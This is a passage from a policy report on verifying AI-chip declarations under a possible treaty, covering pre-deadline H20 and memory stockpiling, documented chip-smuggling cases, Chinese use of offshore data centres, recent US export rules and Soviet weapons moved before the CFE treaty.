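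Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 15% of the H100's computing speed, but according to IFP it runs trained models 20% faster than the H100 because of its memory. In early 2025, as the press reported that officials were discussing tighter limits, the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than $16 billion of H20s. IFP estimates that these orders covered 1.3 million chips, at about $12,000 each.

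The order was for more than six times as many chips as there were in Colossus, the American company xAI's 200,000-chip cluster, which was then the largest in the world. IFP uses this count to compare their sizes, but the order's total computing speed is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly the same as that of Colossus. A treaty that simply converted chips to H100-equivalents by computing speed would therefore record a modest rise in China's holdings, even though the order would have more than doubled its stock of H20s.

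On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. In AllMind's transcript, *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, the company complained that it had no grace period to sell its inventory. The first two rows below come from NVIDIA's accounts (2025) for the quarter that ended on 27 April, and the third from a company forecast in Fortune's *Nvidia manages sales beat despite China restrictions hanging over AI chip giant* (2025). The chip numbers use IFP's price.

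| H20 sales | Value | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Completed in the quarter before 9 April | $4.6 billion | 383,000 |
| Blocked in the same quarter | $2.5 billion | 208,000 |
| Expected loss in the next quarter | $8 billion | 667,000 |

The three rows add up to $15.1 billion, which makes orders of $16 billion believable but doesn't prove them, because some of the completed sales must have filled older orders. Even if all the completed sales belonged to the $16 billion order, Nvidia delivered at most 29% of it before the rule, or about 380,000 of the 1.3 million chips. The true figure may be much lower, since in April IFP still described the whole order as awaiting export.

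Most of the remaining chips apparently never reached the buyers. Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the following quarter and sold some of its inventory elsewhere, according to Fortune (2025). In August the Trump administration said it would allow sales to approved buyers in return for 15% of the proceeds, and Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in a quarter if politics allowed. By December, IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) reported that the US had approved only limited quantities and that Chinese regulators had banned H20 imports.

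### Separating fear of a rule from ordinary demand

Demand for AI chips was growing everywhere in these years, so a large purchase before a rule may not be a response to it. The H20 figures can be used to estimate roughly how much of the buying was due to that growth. According to CSIS, Nvidia earned $17 billion from Chinese customers in its previous financial year, or $4.25 billion a quarter. In the quarter of the licence rule, it sold or tried to ship $7.1 billion of H20s, 67% more. Its total revenue that quarter was about 35% above the previous year's quarterly average. If sales to China had grown at the same rate, they would have been about $5.7 billion. General growth therefore doesn't account for the other $1.4 billion, a fifth of the planned shipments.

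Fear of new limits may explain that excess, but so may DeepSeek's success in January 2025, which made Chinese firms want more chips for running models. A Reuters headline that IFP cites links the jump in H20 orders to the adoption of DeepSeek's models. Orders grew much faster than shipments, but they are a less reliable measure of demand because customers who expect a shortage often order more than they need and cancel later.

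The purchases of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are easier to attribute to the rule. A single estimate puts more than half of a year's shipments in the four weeks before the legal deadline, and ordinary market conditions would not produce that concentration. The reason for the buying earlier in 2024 is less clear. Dawn reports that Micron had stopped selling HBM to China the year before and that American AI companies had booked the other makers' capacity, so Chinese firms would have turned to Samsung anyway. China's share of Samsung's HBM revenue, about 30% in the first half of 2024, reflects both the expected rule and the lack of other suppliers.

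A fall in demand after the deadline would be another sign that customers had bought early. On 31 January 2025 a Samsung executive predicted a temporary gap in demand for HBM, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung eyes chip recovery in Q2 with its improved HBM3E* (2025). He attributed the gap to both the export controls and customers waiting for an improved product.

The January 2026 rule gave Chinese firms no reason to buy early, because it relaxed the controls. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Shipments to China may not exceed half of those to US customers, but some researchers think this limit would still allow almost a million H200s. A firm that expected the change was better off waiting than buying weaker chips.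 It is too soon to tell whether buyers rushed to buy before the controls tightened in November 2026, because Nvidia will not publish its accounts for those weeks until early 2027.

### What changes when the rule is a count

Chips are worth buying before an export ban, even at a high price, because they become hard to replace afterward. A treaty that only required owners to declare their chips would still let them buy more later, so they would have little reason to stock up in advance unless they feared that limits would follow or wanted a larger baseline for a quota. The Chinese purchases are therefore a better guide to an agreement like MIRI's, which would control new chips and transfers, than to a simple exchange of inventories.

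Supply would also respond differently to a treaty, because in each of these episodes only one country's buyers had a reason to hurry. Samsung could ship millions of memory stacks to China partly because it had failed to win a place in the supply chain for Western AI chips. Nvidia, by contrast, could sell every chip it made, so a larger order from China meant fewer chips for other buyers. If a treaty prompted every country to stockpile at once, prices and waiting lists would probably rise much more than the total number of chips, at least over a few months.

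The purchases are weak evidence about whether the buyers would lie about their chips under a treaty. Most purchases were legal, and the buyers did not have to declare their chips to any international body. Some Chinese firms used shell companies or smugglers to evade US law, but evading a rival's export ban is different from lying in a declaration that one's own government has agreed to make.

IFP's argument about a rule on supercomputers comes closer to testing whether the buyers were honest. US law already barred sales of H20s for clusters above a set speed and density, which about 2,700 of the chips would reach. To stay within that limit, the three companies would have had to divide their order among almost 500 clusters. IFP also suspects that Tencent had already exceeded it, because training its Hunyuan-Large model on a permitted cluster would have taken four to nine months. However,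 the published instructions that mention H20s cover only fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage of training. The evidence suggests a possible breach of the limit, but it does not show that Tencent made a false statement to anyone.

A register that lists only finished AI chips would also have left out the memory stockpile, because on 1 January 2025 the 13 million stacks were still components. With enough processors, and after losses in packaging, they could become about 1.3 million Ascend 910Cs. Each has roughly three quarters of an H100's computing speed, so together they would add about a million H100-equivalents after the baseline date, even if no one had hidden a chip. To close this gap, negotiators would have to include memory and unfinished processors in the declaration, or station inspectors at the plants that assemble the chips.

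## Smuggled chips with false papers and false labels

Unlike most firms that bought chips early, smugglers have to lie about their purchases, because US officials would stop a shipment of advanced AI chips if they knew its contents and destination. Chip smuggling to China is therefore the best available evidence on whether people can misdescribe large numbers of AI chips, and on how such deceptions are discovered.

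### Traced chips and inferred chips

In April 2026, Epoch AI gave a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 of these, and Epoch AI inferred the rest.

| Source of the traced chips | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro case | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
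| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up almost nine tenths of the traced capacity. Prosecutors have brought charges in the Super Micro case, described below. The Megaspeed figure comes from press reports about the company, a Singaporean cloud provider that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found about 86,000. The 50,000 missing chips are inferred from the difference between those two counts, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

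To account for smuggling that nobody has detected, Epoch AI scales up the traced figure. In simplified form:

total = traced chips × share of allegations that are accurate ÷ share of smuggling detected

Its central values are 80% for accuracy and 25% for detection. Suppose that three quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others went to China, about 191,000 H100-equivalents together. Then

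191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 611,000

If authorities and journalists detect 80% of smuggling, the total falls to 191,000, and if they detect only 10%, it rises to 1.5 million. Epoch AI's simulation, which varies all the inputs at once, gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The result depends mostly on the detection rate, which nobody has measured for chips. Epoch AI based its central value partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that these crimes are better comparisons than drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often reconstruct the earlier deals.

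A second method estimates sales on the black market inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, most handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then raised the result to include chips that buyers import without a dealer. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The published figure of 660,000 combines the two methods. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because both use some of the same press reports and probably count some of the same servers.

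*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), an earlier report by the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate comes from a simulation that extrapolates from known cases. CNAS researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for chips that US law bars from China. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

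The medians of 140,000 and 660,000 differ mainly because CNAS counted chips over one year, while Epoch AI measured computing capacity over two. Epoch AI's comparison separates the two effects. Its single-year rows do not sum exactly to the last row because they are medians.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
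| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

For 2024, Epoch AI's chip count is about 25% higher, but its capacity estimate is about 50% higher because it assumes that smugglers carried more H100s and H200s and fewer of the older A100s. Smugglers moved more chips in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks about half of those were from the faster B200 generation.

### Replica servers in a warehouse

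The largest prosecution involves servers from Super Micro Computer, an American manufacturer that builds them around Nvidia chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that in 2024 and 2025 a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction. Company-1 allegedly posed as the final user while large numbers of the servers went on to China.

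At least $510 million worth, a fifth of the $2.5 billion total, went to China in about three weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. According to Fortune (2026), one message in the indictment urged colleagues to "run fast before May 13", apparently because export rules were about to change. Smugglers, like the lawful buyers of memory and H20s, seem to have hurried to beat a deadline. Epoch AI notes that the $510 million is the only sum the indictment explicitly says reached China, so Epoch counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion as having gone there.

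Super Micro's own compliance staff were already suspicious. They put shipments to Company-1 on hold as its orders grew and started an audit in late 2024. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

In August 2025, compliance staff checking whether Company-1 still had the servers counted 2,107, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers were already in China. At eight chips per server, 2,107 servers would hold about 17,000 chips, roughly a fifth of the 80,000 that Epoch AI attributes to the case.

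The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection for December. Prosecutors allege that Sun and a broker changed the labels and serial numbers on some of the same replicas to prepare for it. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* adds that the inspector did not see the real servers. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations on 18 December, and the Justice Department published images from the recording with the charges. Prosecutors also cite encrypted messages in which the defendants discussed order sizes, destinations in China and ways to keep the compliance team from finding out.

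Company-1's size was another warning sign. Prosecutors say that it could neither store nor use so many servers, and that false leases made its data-centre space look sufficient. If about half of the 80,000 chips were B200s and the rest were H100s or H200s, the chips alone would have drawn nearly 70 megawatts. An auditor could have compared that figure with Company-1's electricity supply without opening any boxes.

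### Chips under an invented brand

Another investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, concerned chips that left the United States under false descriptions. The most detailed account is the sworn statement by Fox (2025), a Commerce Department agent, in *Criminal Complaint*. The statement supported charges against Benlin Yuan, the head of an IT company in Virginia.

On 10 May 2025, a representative of a logistics company told agents about pallets in a New Jersey warehouse and gave them photographs from earlier shipments that showed Nvidia products. Two days later, an undercover agent watched two workers cover Nvidia's labels with labels for "Sandkyan", a brand that appears not to exist. One of the workers told the agent that the new labels were for export. US export records described the same network's shipments as adapters. The agents detained about $30 million worth of equipment, including 91 boards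 with eight H200s each. Those 728 chips are 45 times the threshold in MIRI's draft agreement.

The suspects then unwittingly confirmed what the goods were. They believed the undercover agent had stolen the goods and offered $1 million to get them back, but insisted on an inspection before paying. Six inspectors arrived with an inventory that listed the 91 H200 boards and included pictures of Nvidia boards under Sandkyan labels. Owners who falsely describe their chips still need an accurate list for themselves, and a verifier who obtains it can compare it with the declaration.

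An employee of Yuan's company was also cooperating with the agents. On 28 May, he told them about another shipment in the company's office, and he later handed over the Nvidia labels he had removed from it as instructed. The agents followed the shipment to a warehouse, where new labels described the contents as electrical controllers. After their visit, the shipping papers were changed to name a different destination. On 10 June, the agents opened all 26 boxes and found 85 A100s worth about $663,000.

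Fox also describes an attempt to invent a purchase history for the detained equipment. The suspects discussed presenting Yuan's company as the buyer, but Yuan allegedly warned that the dates on existing documents would not fit. A planning document listed the missing contracts, invoices and correspondence. Unlike a false label, which only has to deceive people who look at the chip, a false purchase history also has to match records that suppliers, shippers and banks already hold.

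### Charges and convictions

Only some of these allegations have led to convictions. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, the Houston businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips from this case, because the plea deal indicates that this many reached China. At about $31,000 per chip, $160 million would have bought roughly 5,000, so estimates based on announced sums can greatly overstate how many chips arrived.

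Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, on 8 October 2026 (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). EconoTimes reports that he must provide information and testify if prosecutors ask. His plea makes it much harder to dispute that the scheme existed, but it does not establish the full $2.5 billion or Liaw's part in it. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

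The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges against Greg Lui, a technology company owner who allegedly used false paperwork and routed shipments through third countries. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China.

| Defendant | Alleged or admitted conduct | Legal position |
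|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Hao Global | Smuggling and unlawful exports | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
| Yuan | Conspiracy to break export controls | Charged in November 2025 |
| Fanyue Gong | Directing the relabelling in Operation Gatekeeper | Arrested in December 2025 |
| Sun | Conspiracies in the Super Micro case | Guilty plea, October 2026; sentencing due in September 2027 |
| Liaw | Conspiracies in the Super Micro case | Not guilty plea; due in court in May 2027 |
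| Chang | Conspiracies in the Super Micro case | At large in Taiwan |
| Lui | Smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers | Charged in October 2026 |

### What an inspector learns from a serial number

If the Super Micro allegations are true, the auditors may well have counted the 2,107 objects correctly, but they were wrong to assume that each was a working server. A serial number on a case doesn't show what is inside, and anyone can move the sticker to another case. A register like MIRI's would have the same weakness if inspectors only checked labels against its entries.

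Replicas can also defeat a chip balance. Suppose a country acquires 50,000 working chips and declares 50,000, but 5,000 of the declared chips are replicas. The 5,000 working chips they replace are running at a site that inspectors do not know about. Acquisitions minus declarations still equals zero, so the records show nothing missing.

Inspectors can guard against this by switching equipment on. They could select servers at random, read the identifying numbers stored in the chips, and set a calculation that only working chips of the declared type could finish in the time allowed. If a fraction *f* of the servers are replicas and inspectors test *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one replica is approximately

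1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If all 2,107 servers had been replicas, a single test would have exposed them. If one in ten had been replicas, the inspectors would have needed 29 tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If one in a hundred had been, they would have needed about 300 tests for the same chance. Testing a sample is therefore better at exposing a large deception than at finding a few missing machines.

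A test of this kind is harder to run on chips in storage, because inspectors would need power, cooling and somewhere to connect them. An owner could exploit this by listing many chips as spares. Even a successful test shows only that a chip worked at that site on that day, and the owner could move it afterwards. CNAS recommends software that would let owners prove that their chips are outside China, which could help between inspections.

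The timing of the alleged relabelling suggests that advance notice helped the deceivers. If Sun and the broker had to change serial numbers on the eve of the inspection, the replicas probably did not match the records a few days earlier, and an unannounced inspector would have had a better chance of noticing. Inspectors cannot always arrive without warning, since they may need visas, safety briefings and an escort. But they can keep some surprise by choosing which servers to test only once they are inside.

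Advance notice of an inspection matters less if the inspectors are unreliable. The Next Web reports that one of the company's auditors was allegedly out enjoying himself when he should have been at a separate inspection. Treaty inspectors from a rival country would have less reason to look away. But they would also know less about the company's equipment than its own staff, who were suspicious enough to stop shipments but still did not end the scheme.

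### When the deceiver is a government

Much of the evidence against these smugglers came from people and records they did not control. The logistics company's representative talked to agents, an employee cooperated, and the US government could search its own export records and seize goods in New Jersey. A state hiding chips would control its own customs and police, so it could keep foreign investigators out of a warehouse and punish an employee who spoke to them. Chips already in the country would not need false export papers, and officials could make domestic registers match.

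A state might also leave far fewer traces in the market. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise them, which is how CNAS found its 132 listings. A government with a secret reserve would have no reason to advertise. Epoch AI's central assumption that a quarter of smuggling is discovered is therefore a poor guide to how much of a state's hidden stock inspectors would find.

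Foreign records would still be useful. Hsu's company received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China, and the Chinese government could not erase a US bank's record of them. A manufacturer can also compare what it sold with what it finds at customers' sites, as Nvidia did at Megaspeed, although it needs permission to enter. Better funding might help too. CNAS calculated that smugglers in just three reported cases probably made about $140 million in profit, while the US bureau responsible for export controls had about $55 million a year for enforcement. An inspectorate with more money and a right of entry might do better than these investigations did, even against a state.

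Smuggled chips would also be a problem for a government that wanted to declare honestly. China's government may not know who has them, and their owners would have reason to stay silent, because serial numbers in a register could lead American investigators back to the sellers. If the median estimate is right, about a third of China's capacity at the end of 2025 came from smuggled chips. Negotiators might have to promise that nobody would use the declaration to prosecute past smuggling, or accept a register that omits many of these chips.

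## Chips owned in one country and installed in another

A Chinese company can use advanced chips without smuggling them by installing or renting them in another country. Several companies have done this in Southeast Asia, often within US law. If a treaty counts chips by territory and the host country stays outside it, these chips could go uncounted without anyone making a false statement.

### One firm in three countries

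Suppose a firm based in country A runs 100,000 identical chips. It owns 50,000 in country A and 30,000 in country B, and rents 20,000 in country C from a local cloud company. The counting rule determines how many of these chips each country should declare.

| Counting rule | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| By place | 50,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| By owner | 80,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
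| By user | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 100,000, so the choice of rule would not affect the world total if every country took part. But if only A has joined, the declared total is 50,000, 80,000 or 100,000, depending on the rule. If the firm then ships its home chips to B during the notice period, A's count by place falls to zero, even though the firm still has all its computing power.

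A count by place is the easiest to check, because inspectors can visit the buildings. A count by owner still covers chips shipped abroad, but the firm could sell its 30,000 chips in B to a local company and rent them back. Negotiators would also have to define ownership, including how large a foreign shareholding makes a company foreign.

Counting by user comes closest to what a limit on AI training is meant to control, but users can change from hour to hour. If the firm rents the 20,000 chips in C for only 12 hours a day, it uses 10,000 on average and 20,000 at the peak. The cloud company also may not know who controls a customer's account.

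When two countries use different rules for counting chips, they can miss some chips or count them twice. Suppose a company from country A owns 30,000 chips installed in country B. If A counts the chips on its territory and B counts the chips its companies own, neither country lists the 30,000. If A counts by owner and B counts by location, both countries list them.

US export law has already combined these methods. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced, would have set national allowances for imported computing power. According to guidance from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a company's chips would normally count against the host country's allowance, but once the company obtained a special authorisation, its new chips would count against its own allowance. Under the January 2026 rule on H200 sales, BIS also requires licence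 applicants to list remote users that are in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent company is based there.

### Chinese computing in Indonesia and Malaysia

Renting chips remotely was lawful because BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover computing capacity supplied over a network. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, explains that data centres could therefore serve customers in countries to which shipping the chips required a licence.

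| Chinese user | Host and operator | Chips | H100-equivalents | First reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia, Indosat | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | 5,300 | Late 2025 |
| ByteDance | Malaysia, Aolani Cloud | About 36,000 B200s, planned | 83,000 | Early 2026 |

The Wall Street Journal uncovered both arrangements. INF Tech is a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health. Aivres, a server manufacturer in Silicon Valley, sold the chips in 32 racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell AI chips made their way to China*. Indosat apparently bought them after securing INF Tech as a customer. Inspur, a Chinese company on the US trade blacklist, owns a third of Aivres's parent company, and an ownership rule would have to deal with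 shareholdings of this kind.

The chips seem to have stayed in Indonesia, despite PC Gamer's headline. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes a company in Jakarta that operates them and rents out their computing power. They would be assigned to Indonesia if chips were counted by location or owner, and to China only if they were counted by user.

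ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, planned a much larger project in Malaysia, where Aolani Cloud would own and operate 500 racks of 72 chips each for ByteDance's research and development. Nvidia considered this legal if the builders followed US export rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. The Decoder reported that ByteDance was also discussing more capacity in Indonesia.

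The figure of 36,000 chips is a planned total. According to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*, the hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion, but Aolani told the Journal that it was then operating about $100 million worth. A declaration of installed chips at that time would have included at most about 4% of the project by value. Negotiators who wanted an early warning would have to ask for declarations of orders and contracts as well as installed chips.

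Investigators doubt that the 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, stayed abroad. These chips make up much of the traced smuggling. Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described the inquiry in a joint statement. Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US agents inspected the company together with Singaporean police. The criminal investigation continues, and the departments announced no charges against Megaspeed in their statement.

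In November 2026, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang. That link alone does not prove the chips came from Megaspeed.

### The US guidance of May 2026

Buying chips through a foreign subsidiary is legally different from renting them. Since 17 November 2023, US law has required a licence to export advanced chips to any company that is based in China or has an ultimate parent there, even if the buyer is in another country. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into a new worldwide system in January 2025. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that system, exporters could no longer be sure the older requirement still applied.

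BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May 2026 that sellers still needed a licence to supply chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia. It also allowed genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the export rules to keep using, storing and servicing their chips until further notice. Buyers who had bought and installed chips in the intervening year could therefore generally keep running them.

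The legality of those purchases is disputed. US officials worried that Chinese firms had lawfully bought Blackwell servers through subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia, according to The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*. But Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), citing Bloomberg, notes that officials also disputed whether there had ever been a gap. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reports that lawyers described the guidance as a clarification, while Beijing criticised it. Uncertainty about whether a rule applies can give buyers time to buy chips, much as a notice period does.

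Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips bought by Chinese-owned subsidiaries outside China. The largest figure, "hundreds of thousands", comes from one unnamed source who spoke to the South China Morning Post, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy AI chips*. The same article suggests these purchases could explain a 366% rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. They may explain some of it, but American cloud companies have also been building data centres there. It is safer to treat the number of exported chips as unclear, as NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms Outside China* does.

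### The November rule on remote use

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers Chinese companies that only rent chips, which the May guidance did not. BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

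Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 this is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100-equivalents

INF Tech's Indonesian cluster is about seven times that size, and ByteDance's planned cluster is more than 100 times that size. BIS counts data centres together if they share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold just by splitting a customer's computing among linked sites. The rule also applies if an operator later transfers chips from other customers to Chinese ones.

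Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Without one, they must stop or "face future export restrictions", although the rule makes an exception for commercial recommendation systems. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. The rule is only weeks old and open for public comment until January, so its final form and effects are still uncertain.

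### What makes relocation difficult

A large cluster needs electricity, cooling and a suitable building. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 120 kilowatts, so ByteDance's 500 racks would need about 60 megawatts, plus power for cooling. xAI says it built the first 100,000-chip stage of Colossus in 122 days, but it used an existing factory building and brought in gas turbines for extra power. With ten months' notice, an owner could probably fill a data centre already under construction, but starting with an empty site would be much harder.

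Moving chips already in use is also expensive. If 30,000 H100s stand idle for 90 days and could have earned $2 an hour each, the owner loses about $130 million in rent. Sending new orders straight to the host country and leaving the old chips where they are would usually be cheaper, so monitoring only departing chips under a treaty could miss much of the shift to the host country.

The host government has to cooperate, or at least not object, because it controls permits and grid connections. It may also want its own record of what foreign companies install. On 12 November 2026, Malaysia said it was considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to a Korean report by 박 (2026), *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*. Such a law could give treaty inspectors a list to compare with an owner's declaration.

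The host country can seize the chips or cut their power, and a change of government may be enough to make it do so. A rival may also be able to interfere from a distance. For example, the November rule puts pressure on operators in Malaysia to stop serving a Chinese customer, because the operators depend on American technology for replacements and expansion. A company may accept this risk for cheaper or better computing, but a government that wants a secret reserve for a crisis has much more reason to keep it at home.

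Renting chips abroad avoids most of the practical difficulties. A customer can sign a contract with a data centre that has spare capacity, start work without shipping any hardware, and move to another provider if the first is cut off. But the customer gives up some secrecy, because the foreign provider has contracts, payment records and network logs.

### Closing the gap between owners and hosts

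The parties could require both the owner's country and the host country to declare the same chips. In the example above, A would list the 80,000 chips its firm owns worldwide, and B would list the 30,000 on its territory. Inspectors would match the serial numbers on the two lists and count each chip once. Nvidia's check at Megaspeed shows how useful such a comparison can be.

The main objection is that this works only if the host country takes part. If B stays outside the agreement, inspectors have no right to visit the addresses there that A lists. The 20,000 chips that the firm rents in C also stay out of A's total unless cloud companies report their customers, which they may resist for commercial reasons. If the agreement sets quotas, the parties must decide whose quota a foreign-owned chip counts against. A host that had to count such chips as its own would have reason to turn investors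 away.

MIRI's draft requires advance notice of transfers, which would help inspectors follow chips as they leave a party's territory. If only China had to give notice, this would not reveal ByteDance's project, because the racks would go from Aivres to Malaysia without entering China. Sellers and the countries that make the chips would also have to give notice. The requirement would still miss chips moved before it took effect, much as the Soviet Union transferred missiles to its allies before a 1987 treaty, unless the parties also required reports of transfers made since an earlier date.

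Export limits on non-parties would make relocation less attractive by denying hosts new chips and replacements. The November rule is a unilateral version of such limits. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying American companies if the exporter reports the sale. 박 reports that Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing in the region's existing and new data centres. Governments that lose investment as a result may be less willing to admit inspectors.

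Export limits also need the support of every major supplier. If the United States refused to sell to a non-party but China did not, Huawei's Ascend chips could replace part of the lost supply. Even if both countries refused, the non-party would keep all the chips it had received during the notice period, and those could run for years before the lack of replacements mattered much.

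## Soviet weapons moved before two arms treaties

In 1989 and 1990, the Soviet Union moved more than 57,000 tanks, guns and armoured vehicles out of Europe while it was negotiating a treaty that would have forced it to destroy many of them. It had also supplied missiles to three allies without telling the American negotiators, apparently before an earlier treaty abolished its own missiles of that type. In the chip trade, mostly firms and smugglers have tried to get around the rules, but in these cases a government did so, and other governments had to decide how to respond.

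### Twenty-two months' notice

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited tanks, artillery, armoured combat vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Its 22 signatories were the 16 members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, and the Soviet Union's share of the Warsaw Pact total was 13,150. The treaty did not limit weapons on Soviet territory east of the Urals.

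The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991), which recommended that the United States ratify, explains how each country worked out what it had to give up:

reduction = holdings in the area at signature or at entry into force, whichever was greater − national limit

Each tank a country moved out of the treaty area before signature was one fewer it had to destroy, but moving excess weapons out after signature gained it nothing. The Soviet Union declared 20,694 tanks and therefore had to give up about 7,500. If it had also declared the 16,400 tanks it had moved, it would have had to give up about 23,900.

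Most of the dates below come from *Inspections and Verification*, another part of the Senate report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 December 1988 | Mikhail Gorbachev promises to cut Soviet forces in the area by 10,000 tanks and 8,500 artillery pieces |
| 10 January 1989 | The two alliances agree on the aims of the talks |
| December 1989 | Both sides submit draft treaties |
| 27 June 1990 | Negotiators agree on what counts as a tank |
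| Early October 1990 | Foreign ministers settle the main remaining issues |
| 18 November 1990 | Governments exchange figures in Vienna |
| 19 November 1990 | Leaders sign the treaty in Paris |
| 14 June 1991 | The Soviet Union settles the dispute over its figures |
| 17 July 1992 | The treaty takes effect and inspections begin |

Soviet commanders thus knew at least 22 months before the baseline date where the treaty area would end, and they did not have to account formally for their weapons in the meantime. In March 1990, a minister told the British Parliament that governments would formally exchange updated figures only when they signed the treaty (Hansard, 1990).

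### Where 57,300 weapons went

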